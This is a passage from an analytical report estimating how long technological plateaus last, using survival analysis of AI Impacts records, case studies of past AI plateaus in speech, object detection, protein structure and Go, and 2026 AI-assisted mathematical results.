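Some of these plateaus count as ended only because any gain, however small, counts as a breakthrough. If a gain had to be at least 10%, the plateaus for multiplying 4×4 matrices and for the travelling salesman guarantee would not have ended in 2025 and 2020. The matrix multiplication exponent fell a long way in 2026, but it has little to do with the speed of real computers. Pass calls his algorithm "galactic", meaning that its hidden constants are enormous. Sherry and Thompson know of no implementation of the Coppersmith–Winograd algorithm or its successors. They think such cases are exceptions, because the constants barely grew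 between the first and last algorithms in the 65% of families where they could count the steps of both.

Practical software can also improve while the best theoretical results stay the same. Optimisation solvers are programs that firms use to plan schedules, routes and production. In 2010 the US president's council of science advisers cited a planning problem that ran about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for a factor of about 43,000, so the algorithms roughly doubled in speed every year. Sherry and Thompson object that the council drew a general conclusion from linear solvers alone.

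Thorsten Koch and colleagues compared old and new solvers on many problems in *Progress in mathematical programming solvers from 2001 to 2020* (2022) and found slower progress. Over two decades, better algorithms made linear problems about 9 times faster to solve, and problems in which some quantities must be whole numbers about 50 times faster, or roughly 12% and 22% a year. These figures exclude problems that the old solvers could not finish at all. At these rates, a solver would improve by 10% about once a year, whereas the famous theoretical records stood for decades. Comparing only the start and end dates can hide flat years in between, but can hardly hide a plateau of several decades.

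### How long conjectures stay open

A mathematical conjecture is a statement that mathematicians believe but have not proved. Partial progress doesn't settle a conjecture, so the time it stays open is a single wait. In *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time*, written for AI Impacts, Bergal estimated how long these waits last. She used conjectures mentioned on Wikipedia, which the group listed in 2014 and updated in 2020, and applied a Kaplan–Meier estimator, a survival analysis method that includes the conjectures still open. An exponential curve with a half-life of 117 years fits the data closely, and she rounds this to about 100 years.

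An exponential curve implies a constant hazard rate, here about 0.6% a year, so a conjecture that has been open for a century would be as likely to be solved next year as one posed recently. But the sample includes only conjectures that people remember. Bergal points out that problems may become famous because they are hard, which would make waits look longer, and that people may forget old conjectures unless somebody solves them, which would make waits look shorter. There are also few data points for the longest waits.

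### What AI systems changed in 2026

AI systems have since helped settle several questions that had been open for much of a century. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In May 2026, 80 years later, an OpenAI model found arrangements with more such pairs than he had conjectured possible. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* reports that nine mathematicians signed a companion paper after checking the proof.

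The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, is about polynomial formulas that move points in space. It says that if a quantity called the Jacobian determinant has the same non-zero value everywhere, the formulas never send two points to the same place. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 Levent Alpöge, using Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced formulas whose determinant is −2 everywhere but which send three different points to the same place. Anyone with the formulas can check this by calculation.

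The status is less clear for OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a nearly 90-year-old question about fluid motion. OpenAI published it with a proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes how Anders Hansen of Cambridge and his team then showed that the Lean proof does not match the written one. Hansen still thinks the Lean version contains a solution.

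OpenAI's largest release, on 6 October, contained 722 manuscripts in 372 families of related results. About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). The company withdrew three manuscripts within a day because of a sign error, and it revised 14 others. The number theorist Kevin Buzzard looked at thirty manuscripts in his own field and found seven relevant, only one of them verified in Lean, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026).

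A few confirmed results do not by themselves prove that waits have become shorter. Among 300 famous open conjectures, a hazard rate of 0.6% a year would produce about two solutions a year without AI. The October release is potentially much stronger evidence. OpenAI had posed roughly 4,000 problems to its model, according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. At the old rate, about 24 of 4,000 conjectures would be solved in a year. Even if only a third of the 372 families prove correct, that would be about five times as many.

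The comparison is rough, because most of the 4,000 problems are surely less famous than those on Wikipedia, and many may be easier. Some may never have been open problems, since several mathematicians suspect that the model generated some of the questions itself. Lists of open problems can also mislead. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had only found existing solutions. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed them, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution, as The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* recounts. Waits measured from such a list can therefore include years after a problem was solved.

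## How long did earlier plateaus in artificial intelligence last?

Earlier plateaus in AI were mostly shorter than those in other fields. Four tasks have numerical records from before and after a plateau: transcribing telephone conversations, finding objects in photographs, predicting the shapes of proteins, and playing the board game Go. Their plateaus lasted about 3 to 14 years. Neural networks ended most of them, but had taken much longer than that to become useful. All of these plateaus have ended, and they are separate from the claims since 2024 that language models have stalled.

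### Speech recognition

Researchers measure speech recognition by word error rate, the number of words a system gets wrong, leaves out or inserts, divided by the number of words spoken. Their usual test for conversation is Switchboard, a collection of telephone calls between strangers on a set topic. Conversation is much harder to transcribe than dictation. *Learning string edit distance* reports that in the summer of 1996 the same technology had an error rate above 45% on Switchboard but below 5% on speech read aloud, so someone who tracked only read speech would have thought the problem nearly solved.

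*The IBM 2015 English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System* (Saon, Kuo and colleagues, 2015) reviews the record up to its own result. The table adds three later figures.

| Year | Word error rate on Switchboard | Who reached it |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 43% | IBM |
| 2000 | 19.3% | Cambridge University |
| 2004 | 15.2% | IBM |
| Before 2015 | 12–14% | Several groups, with deep neural networks |
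| 2015 | 8.0% | IBM |
| 2016 | 5.8% | Microsoft |
| 2017 | 5.5% | IBM |
| By 2022 | 4.3% | Best published result |

The plateau in speech recognition lasted about seven years, from 2004 to 2011. Saon and colleagues call 2004 the height of development for the older systems, which used Gaussian mixture models to describe each speech sound as a blend of bell curves. In 2011 Frank Seide and his colleagues showed that deep neural networks did much better. People sometimes date the plateau from 2000, but the error rate fell by a fifth between 2000 and 2004. The plateau's length is approximate, because the 2004 error rate comes from different recordings than those of 2000 and 2015. Seide's comparison was also with older models in general, so the 2004 record may have stood a little longer. Saon and colleagues, writing in 2015, do not call these years a plateau.

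Extrapolating from past trends, they expected machines to match human accuracy, an error rate they put at about 4%, within a decade. Seventeen months later, Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, reported that Microsoft's system had an error rate of 5.8%, compared with 5.9% for professional transcribers. IBM's researchers rejected the claim of parity in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), because expert transcribers asked to work carefully made fewer errors than Microsoft had measured. *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (2022) put the best published rate at 4.3%, still slightly above the original 4% estimate of human error. Whether the forecast was far too cautious or still unfulfilled after seven years therefore depends on whose estimate of human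 accuracy we use.

### Object detection

In the PASCAL VOC contest, a program had to draw a box around every object from 20 categories, such as cats and bottles, in photographs. Its score, the mean average precision, rose if it found more objects or raised fewer false alarms. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013) wrote in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* that performance had "plateaued in the last few years". They described progress from 2010 to 2012 as slow, with small gains from combining methods that already worked.

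This is the clearest case of researchers using the word "plateau" at the time. But they used it in the paper that ended the plateau, where describing earlier progress as flat makes the new result look better. On the 2010 test, the popular deformable part models scored 33.4%, and the leader on the public scoreboard in late 2013 scored 40.4%. If the first figure represents the frontier when the plateau began, the frontier rose by a fifth before the breakthrough, and under a 10% rule there was hardly a plateau.

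The new system, R-CNN, scored 53.7%. An existing program first proposes about 2,000 regions of the photograph that might contain an object. R-CNN stretches each region to a fixed size and passes it through a convolutional neural network, which checks every part of an image for the same patterns. The network turns the region into 4,096 numbers, and a simple classifier for each category scores them. An earlier system that used the same proposals but hand-designed image features scored 35.1%. R-CNN scored 50.2% even without a final step that adjusts the boxes, so most of the improvement probably came from the network's features.

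### Protein structure

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a particular shape. Every two years since 1994, the Critical Assessment of protein Structure Prediction (CASP) has tested how well biologists can predict the shape from the chain, using proteins whose structures experimenters have determined but not yet published. University of Virginia's *CASP Competitions* defines the main score, GDT_TS, as the percentage of certain backbone atoms that a model places within a threshold distance of their true positions. A random structure scores 20 to 30, and a prediction that scores above 90 is about as accurate as an experiment.

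CASP scores rose dramatically between 1994 and 2002, but the trend line for 2012 was essentially the same as the one for 2002. According to CASP's summary, accuracy for proteins with known relatives then improved more from 2014 to 2016 than in the preceding ten years. The plateau therefore lasted about 14 years if we count from 2002, or 12 if we count from 2004, the end of the decade of fast progress in CASP's account.

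The organisers noticed part of the plateau early, writing in 2003 of an apparent pause in progress on proteins unlike any known structure. Later reviews were more positive, partly because other measures were still improving. For proteins with known relatives, the usual method is to copy a relative's structure, called a template, and adjust it. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction* reports no cases in 2002 where a model beat the best single template by more than 10%, four in 2004 and seven in 2006. Kryshtafovych, Fidelis and Moult (2014), in *CASP10 results compared to those of previous CASP experiments*, also found that template-based models improved substantially over the decade to 2012.

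It is hard to say who was right, because each round uses new proteins, and a harder set could hide progress. *Evaluation of predictions in the CASP10 model refinement category* points out that without an objective measure of difficulty, nobody can tell how comparable two rounds are.

Scores had begun to rise before 2018, when DeepMind's AlphaFold, which usually gets the credit for ending this plateau, first competed. The gains of 2016 came from better matching of proteins to templates, combining several templates, and better selection among candidate models. For proteins without templates, an important advance was predicting which amino acids touch each other in the folded shape. If two amino acids touch, a mutation in one often goes with a compensating mutation in the other, so researchers can look for pairs that change together across related proteins. The precision of the best contact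 predictions rose from 27% in 2014 to 47% in 2016 and 70% in 2018. Average scores for the hardest proteins rose from 52.9 to 65.7 between 2016 and 2018.

AlphaFold 2 then scored above 90 on about two-thirds of the proteins in 2020. Contact predictions had not noticeably improved since 2018, so anyone who used them as a leading indicator would have missed the jump. The plateau lasted 18 years if it ended only when accuracy came close to that of experiments. In *Coevolution took us here, but it's not enough*, the protein researcher who blogs as couteiral attributes much of the 2020 breakthrough to a decade of slow progress toward a single idea.

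### Go

Amateur Go players hold kyu ranks, which count down to 1 as they improve, and then dan ranks, which count up. A weaker player can start with extra stones on the board as a handicap, each worth about one rank. computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs* uses these handicaps to put programs' games against people on one scale. In 1997 the program Handtalk, starting with 11 extra stones, beat two of three trainee professionals, which implies a strength of about 6 kyu.

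Progress in computer Go then slowed. The British Go Association's *History of Go-playing Programs* describes programs as still advancing in 2006, but at a slower rate. According to computer-go.info, faster processors had little effect on playing strength from about 2000 to 2006. Chess programs used the extra speed to look further ahead, then judged the resulting positions with a formula. Nobody had a good formula for judging Go positions, so looking further ahead helped much less. Both accounts were written in hindsight, and they describe a slowdown of about six years rather than a complete stop.

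In 2006 Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári published an algorithm that removed the need for such a formula. The method, now called Monte Carlo tree search, plays many random games to the end from the current position, tracks which moves lead to wins, and spends more of its later games on the promising ones. More computing power allows more games, which give better estimates. According to *Trends and Observations in Computer Go*, this was the first time that the strength of a Go program scaled with hardware.

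Computer-go.info converts a program's 2008 win over an 8-dan professional with nine handicap stones to a rank of about 1 kyu, and a 2012 win over a 9-dan professional with four stones to between 5 and 6 dan. Programs gained about five ranks in the 11 years after 1997 and another five in the next four years. But single games are weak evidence, and players who knew a program's weaknesses could do far better. As late as 1998, very strong players beat programs even after giving them 25 to 30 handicap stones.

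Ratings from a server where programs play each other give a different impression. In *CGOS max rating graph*, Yamashita (2020) describes progress up to 2012 as slow and sees a big jump on the full-sized board in 2016, when deep learning arrived. The server was down from 2012 to 2015, so Park and Magee's objection about missing data may apply to this jump.

Go programs may have plateaued a second time in those years. In 2012 Zen reached 6 dan on a public server, in games with 15 seconds per move. A 6-dan amateur still beat Crazy Stone in 2014, and he beat Zen by three games to one in October 2015. That same month DeepMind's AlphaGo beat the European champion, a professional, 5–0 without a handicap. AlphaGo combined tree search with two neural networks. It also ran on far more powerful hardware, with 1,202 processors and 176 graphics processors, whereas programs at one event in November 2014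 ran on laptops with two cores.

Before AlphaGo, Go researchers wrote in IEEE Spectrum's *AIs Have Mastered Chess. Will Go Be Next?* that programs using tree search had a chance of mastering the game. They were partly right, since AlphaGo used tree search, but it also used neural networks to judge positions, a step earlier programmers had tried to avoid.

### Why neural networks took so long

An artificial neural network consists of simple units that pass signals to one another, and it learns by changing the strength of the connections between them. Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts published the first computational model of neurons in 1943, and Frank Rosenblatt developed the perceptron, an early network that could learn, in the late 1950s. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert gave their "intuitive judgment" that extending perceptrons to many layers would be "sterile". O'Toole (2026),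 in *Quote Origin*, calls this the greatest misjudgment in the history of modern technology. Questions about deeper networks "simmered for decades" (Josić, 2025).

Backpropagation calculates how each connection in a deep network should change, starting from the network's error and moving backwards through the layers with the chain rule from calculus. Many researchers discovered it independently, but David Rumelhart, Geoffrey Hinton and Ronald Williams demonstrated its power in 1986, according to a University of Houston account. Researchers used convolutional networks heavily in the 1990s, but Girshick and colleagues recount that these networks fell out of fashion when a rival technique, the support vector machine, became popular. Interest returned in 2012, when Alex Krizhevsky and two colleagues used a convolutional network to win the ImageNet image classification contest.

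The 2012 breakthrough came 69 years after the first model of a neuron and 26 years after the demonstration of backpropagation. The second figure is the better measure of the delay between a workable method and its breakthrough. But neither period was a plateau in overall performance, because other methods kept raising the best scores for much of that time.

Much of the 26 years was probably spent waiting for data and computing power. Krizhevsky's network learned from 1.2 million labelled images, and the contest that supplied them had begun only in 2010. Computers had also become far more powerful, first through rising clock speeds and then through graphics processors. Girshick and colleagues describe the changes to the network as "a few twists" on a design by Yann LeCun that predated the years of neglect. If the necessary images had existed for only about two years before someone used them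 successfully, this fits Potter's conclusion that most inventions are made soon after they become possible.

To separate ideas from inputs properly, we would have to try the new method with the old inputs, and the old method with the new ones. The speech results come close to the first test. Saon and colleagues trained a pair of networks on 262 hours of speech, all from the original Switchboard recordings of the 1990s, and got an error rate of 10.5%. A similar pair trained on nearly 2,000 hours reached 9.6%. Both pairs used an old language model, the part of the system that estimates which word sequences are likely. Researchers in 2004 therefore had enough recordings to cut their record error rate of 15.2% by nearly a third, if we ignore the difference in test sets. They lacked either the computing power or the knowledge of how to train such networks, but we can't tell which from these figures.

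Go is the second test. Processor speeds doubled about every two years, so programmers in 2006 had roughly eight times as much computing power as in 2000. The extra power did little to improve their old methods, so they were clearly waiting for a new idea.

Object detection needed both. R-CNN depended on ImageNet because the detection contest had too few labelled photographs to train a large network from scratch. But a network alone did not guarantee success. Christian Szegedy and his colleagues used one at about the same time to predict objects' positions directly, and scored 30.5% on the 2007 test, where R-CNN scored 58.5%.

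### AI winters

Historians usually place the first AI winter, or slump in funding, in the mid-1970s and the second in the late 1980s and early 1990s. All the plateaus described above began after both winters, in 2000 or later.

Computer Go shows most clearly that funding and performance can change independently. In 1987, at about the start of the second winter, the Ing Foundation of Taiwan began to sponsor annual tournaments, offering 40 million Taiwanese dollars, more than a million US dollars, for a program that could beat trainee professionals without a handicap. From about 1990, more and more programmers worked on Go full time. Nobody won the top prize, and the foundation ended its sponsorship after the 2001 tournament. The breakthrough in tree search came five years later. A forecaster who relied on the prizes would have expected a breakthrough while they were offered and none after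 they ended. Large companies spent heavily on Go in AlphaGo's time, however, so money may well have mattered for that advance.

### Brooks's argument

The roboticist Rodney Brooks sees a general pattern in the history of technology, which he summed up on 8 November 2026 in *Does until it doesn't and doesn't until it does* as "Things work until they don't" and "Things don't work until they do."

Brooks thinks that neural networks and reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error from rewards) may reach their limits, as steam power did, and he says that nobody knows when. Steam engines pumped water out of coal mines from 1712, and later drove factories, railways, ocean-going ships and electricity generators. By about 1900, though, engineers with new problems were choosing other engines. Steam lost the competition to drive cars, and it was unsuitable for aeroplanes. Brooks also argues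 that new technologies take decades of sustained effort to become practical, so people should already be working on whatever comes after today's methods.

The steam example concerns the range of uses for a technology, not its performance. In the series AI Impacts collected, steam power plants were still becoming more efficient in the 1950s, half a century after Brooks says steam ran out. If neural networks follow the same course, they could keep improving at what they already do, even if other methods solve the next set of problems.

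The first half of the argument fits the four AI tasks fairly well. Gaussian mixture models worked in speech until about 2004, and hand-designed features worked in vision until about 2010. In each task, a different method later did better. But the new systems rarely discarded the old methods completely. Saon and colleagues still used Gaussian mixture models to line up their recordings with the transcripts, and AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search.

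The statement is too vague to be wrong as a forecast, though, because it applies equally to a method that will fail next year and to one that will last two centuries. Brooks has made more specific predictions elsewhere. In January 2018 he expected the popular press to run stories by 2020 that the era of deep learning was over, and a generally agreed "next big thing" beyond deep learning to emerge between 2023 and 2027. Large language models, which came to prominence in that period, are themselves deep neural networks.

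The claim about decades has mixed support. Brooks's *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (August 2026) allows ten to twenty years for a research idea to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and longer for some. He describes neural networks as "sixty years in the research making", which roughly matches the time from 1960, when the modern kind of artificial neuron became standard, to today's language models. Heat-assisted disks and extreme ultraviolet light also took decades, but Monte Carlo tree search did not. A Go program using it won a gold medal on a small board in 2006, the year Kocsis and Szepesvári published, and by 2010 Zen was rated 3 dan on the full board. Brooks could reply that random simulation and tree search are each much older, but almost any technology will have taken decades if we can choose when its idea began.

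Even where Brooks is right, a plateau can be shorter than the decades of development behind the breakthrough, as the superconducting hydrides showed. Backpropagation was demonstrated in 1986, 18 years before the speech record stalled in 2004, and that plateau lasted only about seven years. R-CNN followed Krizhevsky's result by about a year, because it adapted a method that already worked on a neighbouring task. This fits another of Brooks's claims, that major variations on a newly established idea arrive every six months or so.

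### The lengths compared

| Task and metric | Before | After | Length in years | What ended it | Did people call it a plateau at the time? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech, word error rate on Switchboard | 15.2% (2004) | 12–14% with deep networks | About 7 (2004–2011) | Deep neural networks | No clear case |
| Object detection, mean average precision on VOC 2010 | 33.4% to 40.4% | 53.7% (2013) | About 3 (2010–2013) | A convolutional network trained on ImageNet | Yes, in the paper that ended it |
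| Protein structure, GDT_TS | Trend in 2012 about the same as in 2002 | More gain in 2014–2016 than in the previous ten years | 12 to 14 (to 2016) | Better use of templates, and contact prediction | In part, as a "pause" in 2003 |
| Go, strength against people | About 6 kyu (1997) | About 1 kyu (2008) | About 6 (2000–2006), a slowdown | Monte Carlo tree search | Known only from later accounts |
| Go, strength against people | About 6 dan (2012) | Beat a professional 5–0 (2015) | About 3 (2012–2015) | Neural networks combined with tree search | No clear case |
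| Neural networks, wait for wide use | Backpropagation demonstrated (1986) | ImageNet result (2012) | 26, not a plateau | Labelled images, computing power and better training | Many wrote the approach off |

The table covers only five plateaus in four tasks, and they are hand-picked. Each is in the table because a well-known breakthrough ended it, so the table leaves out plateaus that haven't ended, such as the one in household robots. In July 2026 Brooks wrote that no laboratory had demonstrated a robot able to find its way around almost any American home, with its stairs and clutter. Deep neural networks ended three of the five plateaus between 2011 and 2015, so a forecaster who treats the five lengths as independent evidence would in effect be counting one breakthrough three times.

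## What base rate do the records give?

The five plateaus in AI are too few to give a base rate, and all of them have ended. The 18 plateaus that AI Impacts collected from other technologies are a better starting point. Their median length is about 20 years, and a plateau that has already lasted five years has roughly a 4% chance of ending in any given year. These figures are for plateaus long enough to notice on a graph. In the data of Sood and colleagues, which count any commercial improvement, the typical wait is only 4.5 years.

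### The median length

According to AI Impacts' descriptions, 14 of the 18 plateaus ended. The other four had not ended when the data stopped, after 30 years for tractors, 10 for locomotives, 10 for steam power plants and 53 for crewed altitude. Locomotives are a doubtful case, because AI Impacts says their plateau lasted ten years from 1955, but the data run to 1967. Two more years are hardly enough to show whether progress had resumed, so it makes sense to treat this plateau as unfinished.

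The 14 finished plateaus have a median length of 18 years. The median is still 18 if we count the other four as ending when their data did. Both figures are probably too low because those four plateaus had not yet ended.

Medical researchers have the same problem with patients who are still well when a study closes. The usual solution is the Kaplan–Meier estimate, which Bergal applied to mathematical conjectures and which Clark, Bradburn and colleagues (2003) explain in *Survival Analysis Part I*. Each case contributes information for as long as researchers know that it is still running, then drops out of the calculation. The formula is

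S(t) = (1 − d₁/n₁) · (1 − d₂/n₂) · … · (1 − d_j/n_j),

with one factor for each length, up to t, at which some plateau ended. Here n is the number of plateaus under observation just before that length, d is the number that ended at it, and S(t) is the estimated share that last longer than t.

All 18 plateaus lasted at least five years and four ended at five, so 14/18, or 78%, lasted more than five years. The records for locomotives and steam plants stop at ten years, which leaves 12 plateaus under observation. One of those 12 ended after 12 years, so the estimated share lasting more than 12 years is 11/12 of 78%, or 71%. The table shows the rest of the calculation.

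| Length in years | Under observation just before | Ended | Estimated share that last longer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 18 | 4 | 78% |
| 12 | 12 | 1 | 71% |
| 16 | 11 | 1 | 65% |
| 17 | 10 | 1 | 58% |
| 19 | 9 | 1 | 52% |
| 20 | 8 | 1 | 45% |
| 24 | 7 | 1 | 39% |
| 27 | 6 | 2 | 26% |
| 45 | 3 | 1 | 17% |
| 46 | 2 | 1 | 9% |

The median is 20 years, when the share first falls below half. This estimate is uncertain because there are so few cases, and the usual 95% confidence interval runs from 12 to 27 years. Clark and colleagues warn that the far end of such a curve is often too uncertain to interpret. Here the curve after 27 years depends on four plateaus, so it provides little evidence about how many last half a century.

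The doubtful cases change the median little. It drops from 20 to 19 years if the locomotive plateau ended after ten years. It stays at 20 whether or not Artemis II's gain of under 2% counts as the end of the altitude plateau, because that decision affects only the far end of the curve. It also stays at 20 if the superconductor plateau lasted anywhere from 21 to 38 years.

Removing whole series has a somewhat larger effect.

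| Series removed | Median in years |
|---|---|
| None | 20 |
| Locomotives, crewed altitude or optical fibre | 20 |
| Tractors, land speed, structure height, superconductors or bridges | 19 |
| Steam plants, particle accelerators or light intensity | 24 |
| Any two series | 19 to 27 |

Removing two series raises the median to 27 years only if both are among steam plants, accelerators and light intensity. Those three series include three of the four five-year plateaus and three of the plateaus that lasted 17 to 20 years. The median never falls below 19 years, because several plateaus had similar lengths just short of that. A strict reader would exclude the two accelerator "plateaus", which were only slowdowns, and use a median of 24 years.

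### The hazard rate

Added together, the 18 plateaus lasted 376 years, and 14 of them ended, so the hazard rate is 14/376, or 3.7% a year. If that rate were constant, plateaus would last 27 years on average, with a median of about 19. The average is higher than the median because a few plateaus would last very long. It is also higher than the simple average of 21 years, which treats the four unfinished plateaus as if they had ended. If the plateaus are independent of one another, a 95% confidence interval for the rate runs from about 2% to 6% a year.

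A constant rate fits these data reasonably well. It implies that 69% of plateaus last more than 10 years, 48% more than 20 and 19% more than 45. The Kaplan–Meier estimates for the same durations are 78%, 45% and 17%. A rate that changes as a plateau gets older might fit better, but 14 endings are too few to show much about how it changes.

The collection contains no plateau shorter than five years. Some presumably occurred and went unnoticed, so a plateau had to last five years to be included. Counting those years as time in which it could have ended makes the hazard rate look too low. Excluding the first five years of each of the 18 plateaus leaves 286 plateau-years. The number of endings in that time depends on the four five-year plateaus. If they ended just after the five-year mark, there are 14 endings and the rate is 4.9% a year. If they ended at or just before it, there are only 10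 and the rate is 3.5%. The recorded lengths are too rough to show which is correct.

To forecast from these counts, we also have to allow for uncertainty about the rate. The classic method is Laplace's rule of succession, which estimates the chance of success in the next trial as (S + 1)/(T + 2) after S successes in T trials. Sevilla and Erdil point out in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (2022) that the answer depends on what counts as a trial. Suppose a region has had no earthquakes for ten years. The rule gives a 67% chance of another quiet decade if a trial is a decade, but a 52% chance if it is a year.

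Their alternative treats events as arriving at random at an unknown constant rate, and starts from a prior for that rate that does not depend on the unit of time. After S events in T years, the chance of no event in the next t years is

(1 + t/T)^(−(S+1)).

The formula adds 1 to the number of observed events, as if one more had occurred, so that it works even when none has. For 10 endings in 286 plateau-years, the chance that a plateau lasts another five years is (1 + 5/286)^(−11), or 83%, so the chance that it ends within that time is 17%.

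| Data used | Endings | Plateau-years | Hazard rate | Chance of ending within 5 years | Chance of ending within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All years | 14 | 376 | 3.7% | 18% | 33% |
| After year five, without the five-year plateaus | 10 | 286 | 3.5% | 17% | 31% |
| After year five, with the five-year plateaus | 14 | 286 | 4.9% | 23% | 40% |

The imaginary event adds only one or two percentage points to these chances. Sevilla and Erdil caution that it makes the rule predict an event too soon when there are few data and good reasons to expect a long wait. A technology that seems to be at a physical limit would be such a case.

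Of the 14 plateaus that lasted beyond year five, none ended between years five and ten. At a constant rate of 3.5% a year, two or three should have. This gap could easily be chance, or a result of reading dates off graphs to the nearest five years, so it is a weak reason to expect a five-year-old plateau to last at least another five years.

### The onset rate

AI Impacts counts 23 periods of progress with an average length of 20 years, or about 460 years in total. Technologies entered a plateau 18 times in those years, so the onset rate is 18/460, or about 4% a year. At that rate, a technology improving now would have about a one in three chance of entering a plateau within ten years.

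This is probably too high, because each of Heninger's 11 series contains at least one plateau. Sevilla and Erdil discuss a similar problem with a list of severe pandemics that starts with the Antonine Plague of the second century. If the observation period begins with the first recorded event, that event was certain to be included, so it is not evidence of how often such events occur. Sevilla and Erdil therefore leave the first event out of the count.

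Leaving out the first plateau in each series removes 11 of the 18. Dividing the remaining seven by all 460 years of progress gives an onset rate of 1.5% a year. This is too low, because it excludes the first plateaus but includes the years of progress that led up to them. A fairer method is to start counting when the first plateau ends. By AI Impacts' dates, technologies progressed for about 205 years in total after that point and entered seven more plateaus, which is 3.4% a year.

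The 3.4% rate applies to technologies that have already stalled once. The rate for technology in general may be lower, because some technologies may be much less prone to plateaus and Heninger's method would have missed them. A forecaster with no other information could reasonably use any rate from 1.5% to 3.4% a year, which means a 14% to 29% chance of a plateau starting within ten years.

### Why the wait for any improvement is shorter

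The median plateau in the AI Impacts collection is more than four times as long as the 4.5 years in Sood and colleagues' data. The 4.5-year figure is the median of 25 technologies' average waits rather than of individual waits, but this difference doesn't explain such a wide gap. If waits averaged 4.5 years and ended at a constant rate, about two-thirds would end within five years, compared with 17% to 23% of the plateaus.

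Heninger could not see short plateaus, which accounts for part of the difference. If waits averaged 4.5 years and an observer noticed only those longer than five years, the ones he noticed would average 9.5 years. The rest of the difference probably has more to do with how large an improvement must be to count. Sood and colleagues record a step when the best product on sale improves at all, while Heninger ignores gains too small to visibly change a graph.

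The kind of technology seems to matter less. Among the technologies Sood and colleagues studied, many of which are recent and electronic, the median for the seven introduced before 1940 is still only 5.7 years. Removing crewed altitude, land speed and structure height from the AI Impacts records lowers the median only from 20 to 19 years. These three are the clearest examples of records with little commercial value, which people may not have tried very hard to break.

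Both figures are approximate. Sood and colleagues acknowledge that small improvements may have gone unannounced between the steps they recorded, which would make the true wait for any gain shorter. Their data also leave out unfinished waits, which would make it longer. A forecaster should use 4.5 years for a question about any improvement in the best product on sale, and closer to 20 years for a question about when an obvious standstill will end.

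### Biases in the sample

AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* explains how the researchers found the eight series that they chose because jumps seemed likely in them. They gathered about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora and offering a bounty, and searched Google Images for abrupt graphs. Technologies that progress unevenly probably also have more plateaus, so choosing series this way probably makes the onset rate too high.

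Searching for jumps has a less obvious effect on plateau length. A jump can end a plateau, so the search should favour plateaus that ended. In these eight series, 12 of the 13 plateaus ended, compared with two of the five in the three series from Sahal's book. But these shares greatly exaggerate any difference, because Sahal's data stop around 1970 and his plateaus had less time to end. The rates per plateau-year are close, with 12 endings in 316 plateau-years (3.8% a year) for the eight series and two in 60 (3.3%) for Sahal's three. Two endings are too few to rule out a real difference.

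Long plateaus are easier to notice, so the median is too high an estimate for plateaus in general. Even an observer who could recognise plateaus of any length would come across long ones more often. Suppose half of all plateaus last 5 years and half last 45, for an average of 25. Someone who looks at stalled technologies on a random date will find nine in a 45-year plateau for every one in a 5-year plateau, so the plateaus he finds will average 41 years. The bias is partly harmless for a forecaster, because he too is usually asking about a technology that has been flat long enough for people to notice.

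Sparse data mostly make plateaus look longer. If sources show only that a record improved between 2010 and 2015, AI Impacts dates the improvement to 2015, which can make a plateau look several years longer than it was. Its researchers also put less effort into finding data between two records that were close in value, since little progress could have happened there. This was sensible for studying jumps, but it meant they were most likely to miss small gains during a plateau.

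Sparse data can also hide long plateaus. For example, Heninger's series for structures omits the 3,900-year plateau after the pyramids. Including it would leave the median at 20 years but reduce the pooled hazard rate from 3.7% to 0.35% a year. The median is therefore safer to use than the pooled rate when the sample may contain extreme cases.

Seven of the 18 plateaus began between 1935 and 1943, and the Second World War may have caused or prolonged several of them. Without these seven, the median length is still 20 years and the hazard rate is 3.4%, so the war does not explain why the plateaus are so long. It may have raised the onset rate, since so many plateaus began in those nine years. This clustering also means that the sample provides less independent evidence than 18 unrelated cases would, so the confidence intervals above are too narrow.

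The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the reason a record stops has nothing to do with how much longer the plateau would have lasted. Clark and colleagues give the example of patients who leave a trial because a drug is poisoning them. These patients' prospects differ from those of the patients who stay, so the method no longer works. Sahal's series probably meet the condition, because they all stop around 1970 and were compiled for a book published in 1981.

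The other series are a bigger problem because the researchers did not follow them all to the same date. Heninger extended the altitude series from 1968 to 2023, which added a plateau of 53 years, but he stopped the land speed series at the record of 1997. He did not use AI Impacts' series of airspeed records, which ends in 1976. If the land speed and airspeed records still stand in 2026, as seems likely, they add unfinished plateaus of 29 and 50 years. This raises the median to 24 years and lowers the hazard rate to 3.1%.

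Including abandoned technologies would push the figures further in the same direction. When engineers give up on a technology, people usually stop recording its performance, so its plateau never gets into a collection like this one. Nobody knows how many such cases are missing, but adding six, each flat for 30 years when its records stopped, would raise the median from 20 years to 27 and lower the hazard rate from 3.7% to 2.5%. For a technology that people are still working hard to improve, the original figures may be more accurate.

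## Does a long plateau, or a large research effort, change the remaining wait?

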